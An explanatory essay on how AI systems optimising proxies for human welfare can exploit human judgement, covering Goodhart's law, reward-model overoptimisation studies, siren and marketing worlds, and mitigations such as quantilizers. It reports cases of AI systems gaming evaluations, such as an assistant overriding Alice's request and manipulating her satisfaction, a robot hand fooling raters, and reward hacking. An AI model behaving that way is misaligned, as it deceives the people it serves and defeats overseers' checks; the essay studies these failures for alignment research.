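# Whether optimising for human welfare can exploit weaknesses in human preferences and values

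## What could go wrong when a system tries to improve human lives

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions, preferences or values. Much of it deals with systems that come to pursue goals nobody wanted. A narrower problem arises when a system aims to improve people's lives. No instrument directly measures how well a life is going, so the system has to score its options using what people say, choose, approve of or would endorse on reflection. People forget to mention things, contradict themselves, misjudge what they see and change their minds under influence. A system that searches hard for high-scoring options may find some that score well because of these faults and do little for anyone's welfare.

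Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than steadily encouraging her to eat well. The best policy for that objective is to set aside her original request and support her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request.

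Suppose she gives the assistant a broader instruction, "make my life better." The assistant can draft thousands of plans covering her diet, her work, where she lives and how it talks to her in the evening. It needs a score for each plan to choose among them.

### Four things that can come apart

For any plan, four quantities matter:

- Alice's welfare (W): how well her life would go, for her, under the plan.
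- Her stated preference (S): how the plan fares by what she says she wants and what she ordinarily chooses.
- Her judgement (J): the rating she would give if the assistant showed her the plan.
- The model (M): the assistant's prediction of that rating.

Alice has no time to rate thousands of plans, so the assistant works from M. The figures below are invented, on a ten-point scale.

| Plan | W | S | J | M |
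|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a walking group and cook at home | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Order takeaway, with nightly reassurance about her health | 3 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

An assistant that ranks plans by M will choose the takeaway. The model overrates that plan by six points, and the overrating breaks down into one error for each step:

M − W = (M − J) + (J − S) + (S − W) = 1 + 6 − 1 = 6

Most of the error is the gap between what Alice says she wants and how she reacts to a soothing message. The four quantities share one scale for convenience. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that a single number can represent a person's values, because some values may not be measurable on a common scale.

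What people say they want can differ from what is good for them for many reasons. Some people do not know that a choice will harm them, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Others are addicted, or discount the future so steeply that they value tonight's meal over next year's health. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation, and so want less than they could have. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that, for reasons like these, the preferences people reveal through their choices are not a sufficient target.

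The standard way of inferring preferences from behaviour can count a habit that a person regrets as something she values. It usually assumes what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). Here U is the value she places on an outcome, E is the expected value, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. With two options and β set to 1, a gap of 2 in value means that she picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time. Developers use the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If Alice orders takeaway on 88 evenings in 100, the fitted model assigns takeaway about two more units of value than cooking, because the formula allows for random mistakes but not for a habit she regrets. Learning her biases along with her preferences is not enough to fix this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues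 cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observed behaviour fits even the hypothesis that a person is working against her own preferences, and that favouring simpler explanations does not rule this out.

Showing Alice a finished plan removes some of these errors, since she can object to something she forgot to forbid, but it also introduces new ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using ratings from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping from that angle. The paper also cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even though they had unlimited time.

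A model of Alice's judgement can make the same errors as any statistical learner. She might rate a few hundred plans, and the model has to predict her ratings of the rest, including plans unlike any she has seen.

### What would count as a better life

Theories differ on what welfare is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts them into three families. Hedonist theories define welfare as the balance of pleasure over pain, so the standard is Alice's experience, which her ratings report imperfectly. Desire theories define it as the fulfilment of her desires. This standard is close to stated preference, but many desire theorists count only what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, and her present choices may not show that. Objective list theories hold that some things, often including friendship and knowledge, are good for her whatever her attitude towards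 them.

No theory in these families defines welfare as what the model predicts, or as how Alice rates a plan when she sees it. The informed version of the desire theory comes closest, since it defines her welfare by what she would prefer if she were fully informed. The real Alice, reading a summary on her phone, knows less than that. There is therefore a gap between score and welfare whichever theory is right.

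The theories disagree about which plans are failures. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a standard case in this debate, would give Alice the lifelong experience of writing a great novel while she wrote nothing. A simple hedonist has to count this as an improvement, but a desire theorist need not, because Alice wants to write the novel and the machine leaves that desire unfulfilled. For the same reason, nightly reassurance looks better on hedonism than on the other views, at least until her health fails.

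A theory of welfare can itself contain a loophole. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines a benefactor who injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees your supply. You will wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which will give you no pleasure, though going without it soon becomes painful. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, each weighted by its strength, your fulfilled desires for the drug outweigh your wish never to have become an addict, and the benefactor has improved your life. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers a version that counts only global preferences, which are about one's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. A system that scored plans by the simple sum would recommend the drug even if it measured every desire correctly.

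Gabriel considers the dispute about the nature of well-being relatively narrow, since most people accept core elements such as health, security and social relationships. A plan that ruins Alice's health and isolates her from her friends would normally count as a failure under all three kinds of theory.

### Search, proxies and learned judges

Search here means any process that goes through options and keeps those with high scores. An assistant that drafts a thousand plans and offers the best is searching, and so is a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever earned more reward. The score is a proxy if it stands in for something that people care about but cannot measure. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly, collecting a high score, and never finished the race.

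Nobody can write down a scoring rule for most of what people want from an assistant, so developers train a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements to predict how people would score an output. Casper and colleagues describe three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses such a model. First, people compare or rate the system's outputs. Developers then fit the reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the system by trial and error so that its outputs get high predicted ratings, usually with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In Alice's case, the reward model is M.

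Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the penalty is there because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective" and training is prone to over-optimise it. RLHF is now one of several training methods, and a newer one rewards a system for answers that a program can verify. That helps little with a request to improve someone's life, which has no correct answer to check against, so the assistant still has to rely on human judgement in some form.

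The reward model also discards information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that RLHF treats all feedback uniformly, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. The people who rated outputs for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF, had to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training combined their feedback into a single reward signal. If Alice approves one reply because it is true and another because it is kind, both approvals go into the same number.

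Goodhart's law describes what happens when a system searches for the options that score highest on a proxy. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among the plans that friends might suggest to Alice, the ones she likes are mostly good for her, so her rating is a fair guide. But the top-rated plan out of a million may be either very good or the one whose faults are hardest for her to see. Armstrong has used the term "siren worlds" for whole futures of the second kind.

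El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the practical concern that the breakdown may not be visible under weak optimisation. A trial in which Alice's assistant compares ten plans could go well but give little indication of what happens when it compares ten million.

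### Exploitation without malice

Here, a system exploits an evaluation when it gains a higher score through an error or gap in the evaluation instead of by increasing welfare. It doesn't need a motive to do this. In the table above, moving from the walking group to the takeaway raises the score by three points and lowers Alice's welfare by four. This is an exploit even if no part of the assistant represents the fact that she is worse off.

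*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a stricter definition of a related idea, reward hacking, which also does not refer to intent. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary baseline behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the baseline did. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, yet a policy optimised for average speed did worse on the true reward than human drivers. For Alice, the baseline could be her life without the assistant. If that life scored 5, the takeaway plan would be reward hacking, because it would leave her 2 points lower. If it scored 2, the plan would still exploit her judgement, since it beat a better plan because of an error, but this would call for a different degree of alarm because she would be better off than before.

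A system with hostile goals of its own is a separate problem. An assistant that wants control of Alice's savings might flatter her to get it, and an assistant that only pursues a faulty score of her welfare might send her the same messages. If somebody replaced the faulty score with a perfect measure of her welfare, the second assistant would serve her well, whereas the hostile one would look for a way around the measure. Evidence that an assistant has no hidden aims is therefore reassuring about theft, but it is little reason to think the assistant's plans are good for her.

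### A strong claim and a weak one

The weak form of the claim is that some designs can lead to exploitation, if the score is a poor enough measure of welfare and the system searches hard enough for ways to raise it. The strong form is that a sincere and capable helper would exploit Alice's weaknesses by default. "Sincere" means that the system's only aim is Alice's welfare, as its designers managed to specify it, and "by default" means unless the designers take specific steps to prevent it.

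The robotic hand and the racing boat give the weak form some support, though neither task involved welfare, and Alice's diet is a thought experiment. The strong form needs much more support. Goodhart's law does not establish it, because the law has benign cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes one in which optimising the proxy remains useful because extreme values of the goal are common enough relative to extreme errors. Greater capability could also reduce the risk as well as increase it, since an assistant able to search millions of plans would presumably know a lot about nutrition and about what people like Alice regret.

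Whether that knowledge protects her depends on how the system uses it. If training rewards high predicted ratings, an assistant that could predict her regret would still score better by recommending the takeaway. If the system instead treats her ratings as fallible evidence about her welfare, the same knowledge gives it reason to discount a rating that looks too good. Much of the disagreement about the strong form is over whether designers can build the second kind of system, given that all their evidence about welfare also depends on human judgement.

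Five human weaknesses could cause errors when a system tries to improve someone's life, including omission, contradiction and misjudgement. Alice might ask for better health and not think to add that she wants to keep her friends. She might prefer cooking to takeaway on Sunday and takeaway to cooking on Thursday, which leaves the system no consistent ranking to follow. She might also look at a plan and approve it even though it harms her.

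Exploiting malleability is harder to detect, because the assistant can raise its score by changing Alice instead of her circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what she wants. Unfamiliarity is another weakness, because Alice's sense of what is good for her formed around ordinary choices about food, work and company. If offered something unprecedented, such as a drug that abolishes boredom, she might be confident and badly wrong, much as an image classifier can mislabel a picture unlike any in its training data.

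## How a search picks out the errors in an evaluation

A system that picks the highest-scoring option out of many selects for anything that raises the score, whether real merit or a scoring error. This happens even if the errors are random and average to zero across all the options. The harm depends on how large the rare errors get and on whether they tend to occur with bad options.

### Value plus error

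Suppose that Alice's assistant drafts a batch of plans and gives each one a score M, which is the plan's true value to her, W, plus an error X:

M = W + X

We measure both from the average plan, so an average plan has W = 0. We assume that W and X each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that they are independent, so knowing how good a plan is gives no clue to the error in its score. The variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

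The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top plan out of 1,000 therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. W and X count equally in the sum and have the same spread, so each contributes half of this on average. The plan is worth about 2.3 to Alice, and the other 2.3 is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. With both averages at zero, it is

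E[W | M = m] = m × Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(X)).

If the variance of the error is four times that of the value, only a fifth of a high score reflects the plan's value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 7.2 but is worth about 1.4.

Search still helps Alice under these assumptions. A plan picked at random is worth 0 on average, and widening the search from 1,000 plans to a million raises the true value of the winner from 2.3 to 3.4. However, the winner's score is twice its true value to Alice. A designer who knows the two variances can correct for this by halving every score, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of failure as the easiest to overcome. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so Alice gets the same plan with a better forecast. Correcting the scores changes the choice only if some are less reliable than others. The assistant should then shrink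 the unreliable ones more, which might move a walking group above an exotic retreat that had a higher raw score.

### When large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a normal distribution. Many real quantities, including financial returns, have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Extreme values are therefore far more common than under a normal distribution.

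Suppose W is still normal, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. About one plan in a thousand now scores above 10, and these plans are worth about 0.3 to Alice on average. About one in a million scores above 100, and those are worth about 0.03, so searching harder now makes the result worse. A true value near 10 would be ten standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so almost every plan that scores above 10 is an ordinary plan with a very large error.

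Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem has four conditions:

- W and X are independent.
- W has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If the sum of two independent errors is huge, this is almost always because one of them is huge.
- Extreme values of W are much rarer than extreme errors. The ratio of the two chances has to shrink faster than 1/tᵖ for some p greater than 1, where t is the score.

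Under these conditions, the expected value of W among options scoring at least t returns to its overall average as t grows. In the limit, the search does no better than choosing at random. A companion theorem shows that if the errors have sufficiently thin tails, as normal errors do, and W has no upper limit, the expected value of W rises without bound as t grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly conclude that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower values of the goal.

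When errors are independent of the plans' true value, a search is at worst useless, doing no better on average than choosing at random. Whatever the distribution of the errors, a better plan is at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given score, so the plans that clear it are on average no worse than the rest. The search can select plans that are worse than average only if the errors depend on value, with bad plans getting inflated scores.

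If the errors depend on true value, a search can fail even when the errors are rarely large. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which scores are exact for very good and very bad options but unreliable for middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have thin tails. The highest scores still go to middling options with large positive errors, because excellent options get no such boost, so true value stays in the middling range however high the scores get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to classify these outcomes without assuming independence.

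Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of strings, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked close to normally distributed in two samples and ambiguous in a third. They then ran an automated search for strings with unusually high rewards, but the rewards it found were small. This is some evidence that current reward models have thin-tailed errors, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The evidence concerns the model's predictions, M, and not how often people make extreme errors about their own welfare.

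### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Chance error is one way a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect derived above. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. The coach gets a better team than a random draft would produce, but not as good a team as the players' height suggests. Similarly, if the assistant recommends the employer whose staff report the highest job satisfaction in the city, some of that firm's lead is probably due to its staff being surveyed in a good week.

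In extremal Goodhart, the search moves outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Among people who sleep between five and eight hours a night, those who sleep longer may well feel better. An assistant that extrapolated from them might keep Alice in bed for sixteen hours. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, even beyond the point where extra length helps.

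Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that acting on the proxy may then fail to affect the goal. Suppose gym members are healthier mainly because health-conscious people buy memberships. An assistant that buys Alice a membership raises her predicted health without changing her actual health.

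Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four types that requires another agent with a motive to game the proxy. If a meal-kit company worked out how assistants score dinner plans, it could write its descriptions to score well, and Alice would end up with the kit whose copywriter knew the most about the scoring.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong applied this reasoning to whole futures. In his thought experiment, a superintelligent AI is malicious but has concealed its malice. Its operators allow it only to design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with a way of bringing each one about. Any world the inspectors approve comes about exactly as designed, so the AI can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to offer.

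Armstrong calls everything the inspectors use to judge a design their inspection criteria. These include their values, the questions they think to ask, the summaries they consult and any tricks for finding what a design conceals. A future world contains far more detail than these criteria can cover, so a design could be a siren world, which looks irresistibly good to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering in places they do not check.

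He then removes the malicious AI from the story. A siren world is a possible future whether or not anyone designs it. If a system with no bad intentions searches all possible worlds for those that best satisfy the inspection criteria, it will come across siren worlds too, and the inspectors will find them just as attractive.

Marketing worlds are a milder and probably more common case. They top the ranking because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, but they have no hidden horrors. Armstrong compares a population of independently happy people with puppets whose controller can make them display any feeling. If outsiders rate both groups on a known scale of happiness, the controller can adjust the puppets to get the highest possible rating, while the happy people are busy with their lives and have no reason to keep announcing their happiness. For Alice, the equivalent might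 be a plan in which most of the effort goes into cheerful progress reports.

Adding more checks can make bad worlds rarer among those that pass, but it does not remove the problem. If the system filters worlds by a summary, runs an automated test on those that remain and shows the best to a person, it selects for worlds that pass the filter, pass the test and impress the person. The search is still optimising for a measure, which is now the full set of checks.

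Armstrong considers the objection that it is easier to be good than to fake it. A siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to hide it, so siren worlds should be rarer than good ones. He accepts that this may be true but thinks the argument is weak when applied to marketing worlds, because a world that devotes all its resources to appearances will usually look better than one that devotes some of them to being good.

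Commenters on the argument pointed out that although the world that seems best is unlikely to be the best one, it does not follow that it is worse than average. Suppose that among the worlds that pass a basic inspection, seeming good and being good are unrelated. The best-looking world is then, on average, as good as one picked at random from that group. If anything, this assumption is pessimistic, because people choose inspection criteria to identify what is good.

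This objection is correct but limited, and it matches the result for independent errors. To get something worse than average, Armstrong needs a trade-off between seeming good and being good. Another commenter suggested that one might arise because real improvements get harder to find as a world approaches the best possible, while exploiting a human bias takes about the same effort as before. Among worlds that already look excellent, the easiest way to look even better may then be to exploit the bias, even if something real is lost. The commenter conceded that the winning world could still be very good, though not as good as the best available.

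How much harm a search does when it performs no better than chance also depends on which outcomes it searches over. An average plan from Alice's friends would leave her life roughly as it is, so a chance-level search over such plans only wastes time. An average outcome among all those a superintelligent system could bring about would probably not include Alice at all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a formal model on this difference. A robot that acts at random falls over and nothing much happens, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective rearranges the world to suit it, which is likely to be catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) interprets the gap between these outcomes as the undoing of benefits that past human activity has built up.

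Their main theorem says how much a score would have to convey about people's real preferences before a fully capable system could safely maximise it. In simplified form,

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the greatest chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D roughly tracks how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is needed because a safe outcome may be unattainable, so the score also has to identify alternatives. In the paper's example of a software agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

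The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences do not fit this assumption, since someone who learns that Alice would hate one lonely future can infer that she would hate most lonely futures. The paper partly addresses this by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argues that the requirement can remain just as large. But its model still allows no inference from one group to another. The paper explains precisely how strong optimisation could lead to disaster, but leaves open how closely human values fit the conditions.

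The commenters also argued about whether a narrower search would help. Armstrong supposed, for illustration, that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Drawing fewer worlds helps because the system picks the top-ranked world, and a single siren world will rank above any number of non-siren worlds. A random draw of 10¹⁰² worlds would contain about 100 acceptable worlds and almost certainly no sirens, while a draw of 10¹²¹ would contain about ten sirens, and the system would pick one of them. One commenter objected that a smaller draw leaves the proportion of sirens unchanged, so it should not change the odds of ending up with a bad world, but those odds depend on whether the draw contains any sirens at all.

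An intermediate size is therefore best, provided that bad worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones. Nobody knows the true figures, and if bad worlds were more common, no size would work. Another commenter proposed taking the first world that passes inspection. Armstrong agreed that this was better than ranking a pool because, with his figures, it has only about a one in 10²⁰ chance of picking a siren.

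### Measurements on reward models

Researchers can measure how far a system can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse, although they cannot inspect possible futures. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model, called the gold model, stood in for the human judges. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

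They used two methods of search. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P is the new model and Q is the original. The divergence is zero if the two behave identically. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

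In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and searching beyond that point makes the results worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, far outside the range they had fitted.

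If the proxy's only fault were normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the first calculation above. Its fall has two proposed explanations, both of which involve more than chance error. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues, who found thin tails in other reward models, suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that whatever inflates an answer's score also makes the answer worse.

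Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. A more capable language model did not increase it. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This is slight evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically means greater exploitation, but the comparison covered only two sizes, both small by the standards of 2026.

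Over-optimisation can happen even without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Longer answers are a well-known way to inflate scores, but correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

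More recent work asks how much search a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test questions. Their theory predicts that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

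√min{log N, K},

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the designer allows. The best gold score in each run followed the predicted √(log N) closely.

This growth is slow, since multiplying the data by 500, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log N) by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that designers should let K grow in line with log N. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to N or √N. They distinguish less clearly between √(log N) and log N, because log N fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better once the comparisons contained random mistakes.

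The gold model stands in for Alice's judgement, J, so the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues measure how optimisation widens the gap between M and J. They do not measure the gap between her judgement and her welfare. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this additional source of over-optimisation. The total problem could be larger than the curves show, particularly if developers train systems on user approval.

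### Searching less hard

If strong search causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to search less. The simplest way to do this is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. Armstrong suggests choosing at random among the worlds that people would judge to be really great. Siren and marketing worlds would pass, but merely acceptable worlds would vastly outnumber them. However, Alice then gets a typical acceptable plan when a much better one may be available.

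The required score also has to stay modest. In the heavy-tailed example, plans that scored above 100 were worth almost nothing extra, so choosing at random among them would not have helped. The designer also has to specify the random choice, because a system told only that any plan above the required score is acceptable can still pick the top-scoring one.

Armstrong also proposes restricting the search to realistic worlds. Suppose humanity faces 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which lead to 2²⁵ (about 33 million) possible futures, and the system picks the best one. He argues that so few worlds are unlikely to include a marketing world, and that at least one is likely to be acceptable because the decisions are important. He also requires that none of the decisions launch another AI that optimises for the inspection criteria.

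The safety of this proposal comes mostly from the choice of decisions. Thirty-three million options are still enough that, with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, the largest error among that many independent draws would be around 300. But people picked the 25 decisions for ordinary reasons, so the resulting futures are the kind that people bring about and know how to judge. The drawback is that the method excludes all other futures, including any based on good ideas that nobody thought to include.

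Developers of language models use two related techniques. The first, early stopping, ends training before the true score starts to fall. To do this well, developers need an independent estimate of the true score, or a formula for estimating how much search the data will support, such as the one from Aouad and colleagues. By stopping early, they give up whatever improvement a better proxy would have allowed. The second technique is RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like early stopping and brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

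Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty ineffective. In the earlier example, errors above 1,000 occur in about one in a billion plans. A system that produced such plans 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved as before would raise its average score by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15. If instead one in every 100,000 of its plans had an error above a million, it would gain the same 15 at a divergence of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy tails, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true value than the base model. Training may not find such a policy, and a cap on the reward would rule it out. But a cap is a problem where the real stakes are extreme, since a trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

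Marklund and colleagues offer a more hopeful result about limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a score can carry about people's preferences, some score within that limit, optimised to the right level, does better than acting without any such information. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular score has this property, or show how to find the right level.

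Quantilizers set a firmer limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a safer alternative to maximising agents, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a base distribution D over actions, such as the plans a sensible dietitian might write. As *when to use quantilization* defines it, a q-quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under D.

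The guarantee takes three steps to derive. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which the score may miss entirely, and assume that it is never negative. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and every other action gets a probability of zero. So the quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

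E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base distribution, no matter how misleading the score is.

Suppose the dietitian is equally likely to write any of 10,000 plans, and one of them has a hidden harm of 50 points and the highest score. The expected harm of a random plan is 50/10,000 = 0.005 points. A maximiser always picks the harmful plan, so Alice loses 50 points. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the harmful one. Its expected harm is 0.5 points, which equals the limit of 100 × 0.005.

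If the other plans follow the normal model from the start of the section, the quantilizer's choice is worth about 1.9 to Alice before counting the hidden harm. The best-scoring of 10,000 plans would be worth about 2.7 if none were harmful. She therefore gives up about 0.8 points of benefit to cut the risk a hundredfold.

The bound holds where the KL penalty fails because the bound limits how much more likely any action can become. With q at 1 per cent, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. In the heavy-tailed example, the system that evaded the penalty made certain plans ten million times as likely.

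One critic considered quantilizers a failure for this reason. Picking from the top 1 per cent applies log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection to the base distribution, so the result can be only somewhat better than what that distribution offers. If no dietitian would think of the plan that could transform Alice's health, the quantilizer will not find it. A smaller q allows more improvement but loosens the bound in proportion.

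The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to penalise some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If dietitians regularly recommended something harmful, and the score rewarded it, the quantilizer could recommend it up to 1/q times as often as they do. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, and an assistant that plans Alice's meals, work and evenings for a year makes many choices. When harm comes from a combination of choices, just two rounds at q = 1 per cent can make a bad combination 10,000 times as likely.

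## Values that people leave out of their instructions

An instruction can do harm by leaving out something a person values, even if everything it mentions is right. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to raise her income. She does want more money, and the assistant can measure her income perfectly, so there are no measurement errors to exploit. But she also wants time with her family, which she didn't think to mention. Working longer hours is an easy way to earn more, and it would leave her less of that time.

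### A goal that covers part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each one. She gives a robot a proxy for her utility that depends on only some of these attributes, because listing them all would be impractical. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot changes the world step by step to make the proxy as high as possible.

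In a small version of the model, Alice splits 100 hours a week between earning (a) and her family (b). Her utility is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before. She starts by working 20 hours, and the assistant tries to maximise her income.

| Hours earning | Hours with family | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
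| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first 30 hours that the assistant moves to work make Alice better off, and the next 30 cancel the gain. The assistant keeps moving hours because each one still raises her income. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

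Alice's loss stops at 10 because she can't spend less than zero hours with her family. Her loss would have no limit if every halving of family time hurt her equally, as with a utility of ln a + ln b. Her utility would then start at 7.4, peak at 7.8, and drop to 4.6 with one hour of family time left, 0.5 with one minute and −3.6 with one second. It would keep falling as family time approached zero.

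The general theorem gives two conditions for losses of this kind. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level, however low, whatever method the robot uses.

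Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. If an hour of work were always worth the same to Alice as an hour with her family, every split would give her the same utility and the assistant could do no harm.

In this model, early success is weak evidence that a goal is complete. As Alice's work increases from 20 to 50 hours, her income and her utility both rise, so anyone monitoring the assistant would see the same results as if its goal had left nothing out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same pattern in a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. If the system optimises any two of these, total utility rises at first and eventually falls below its starting point.

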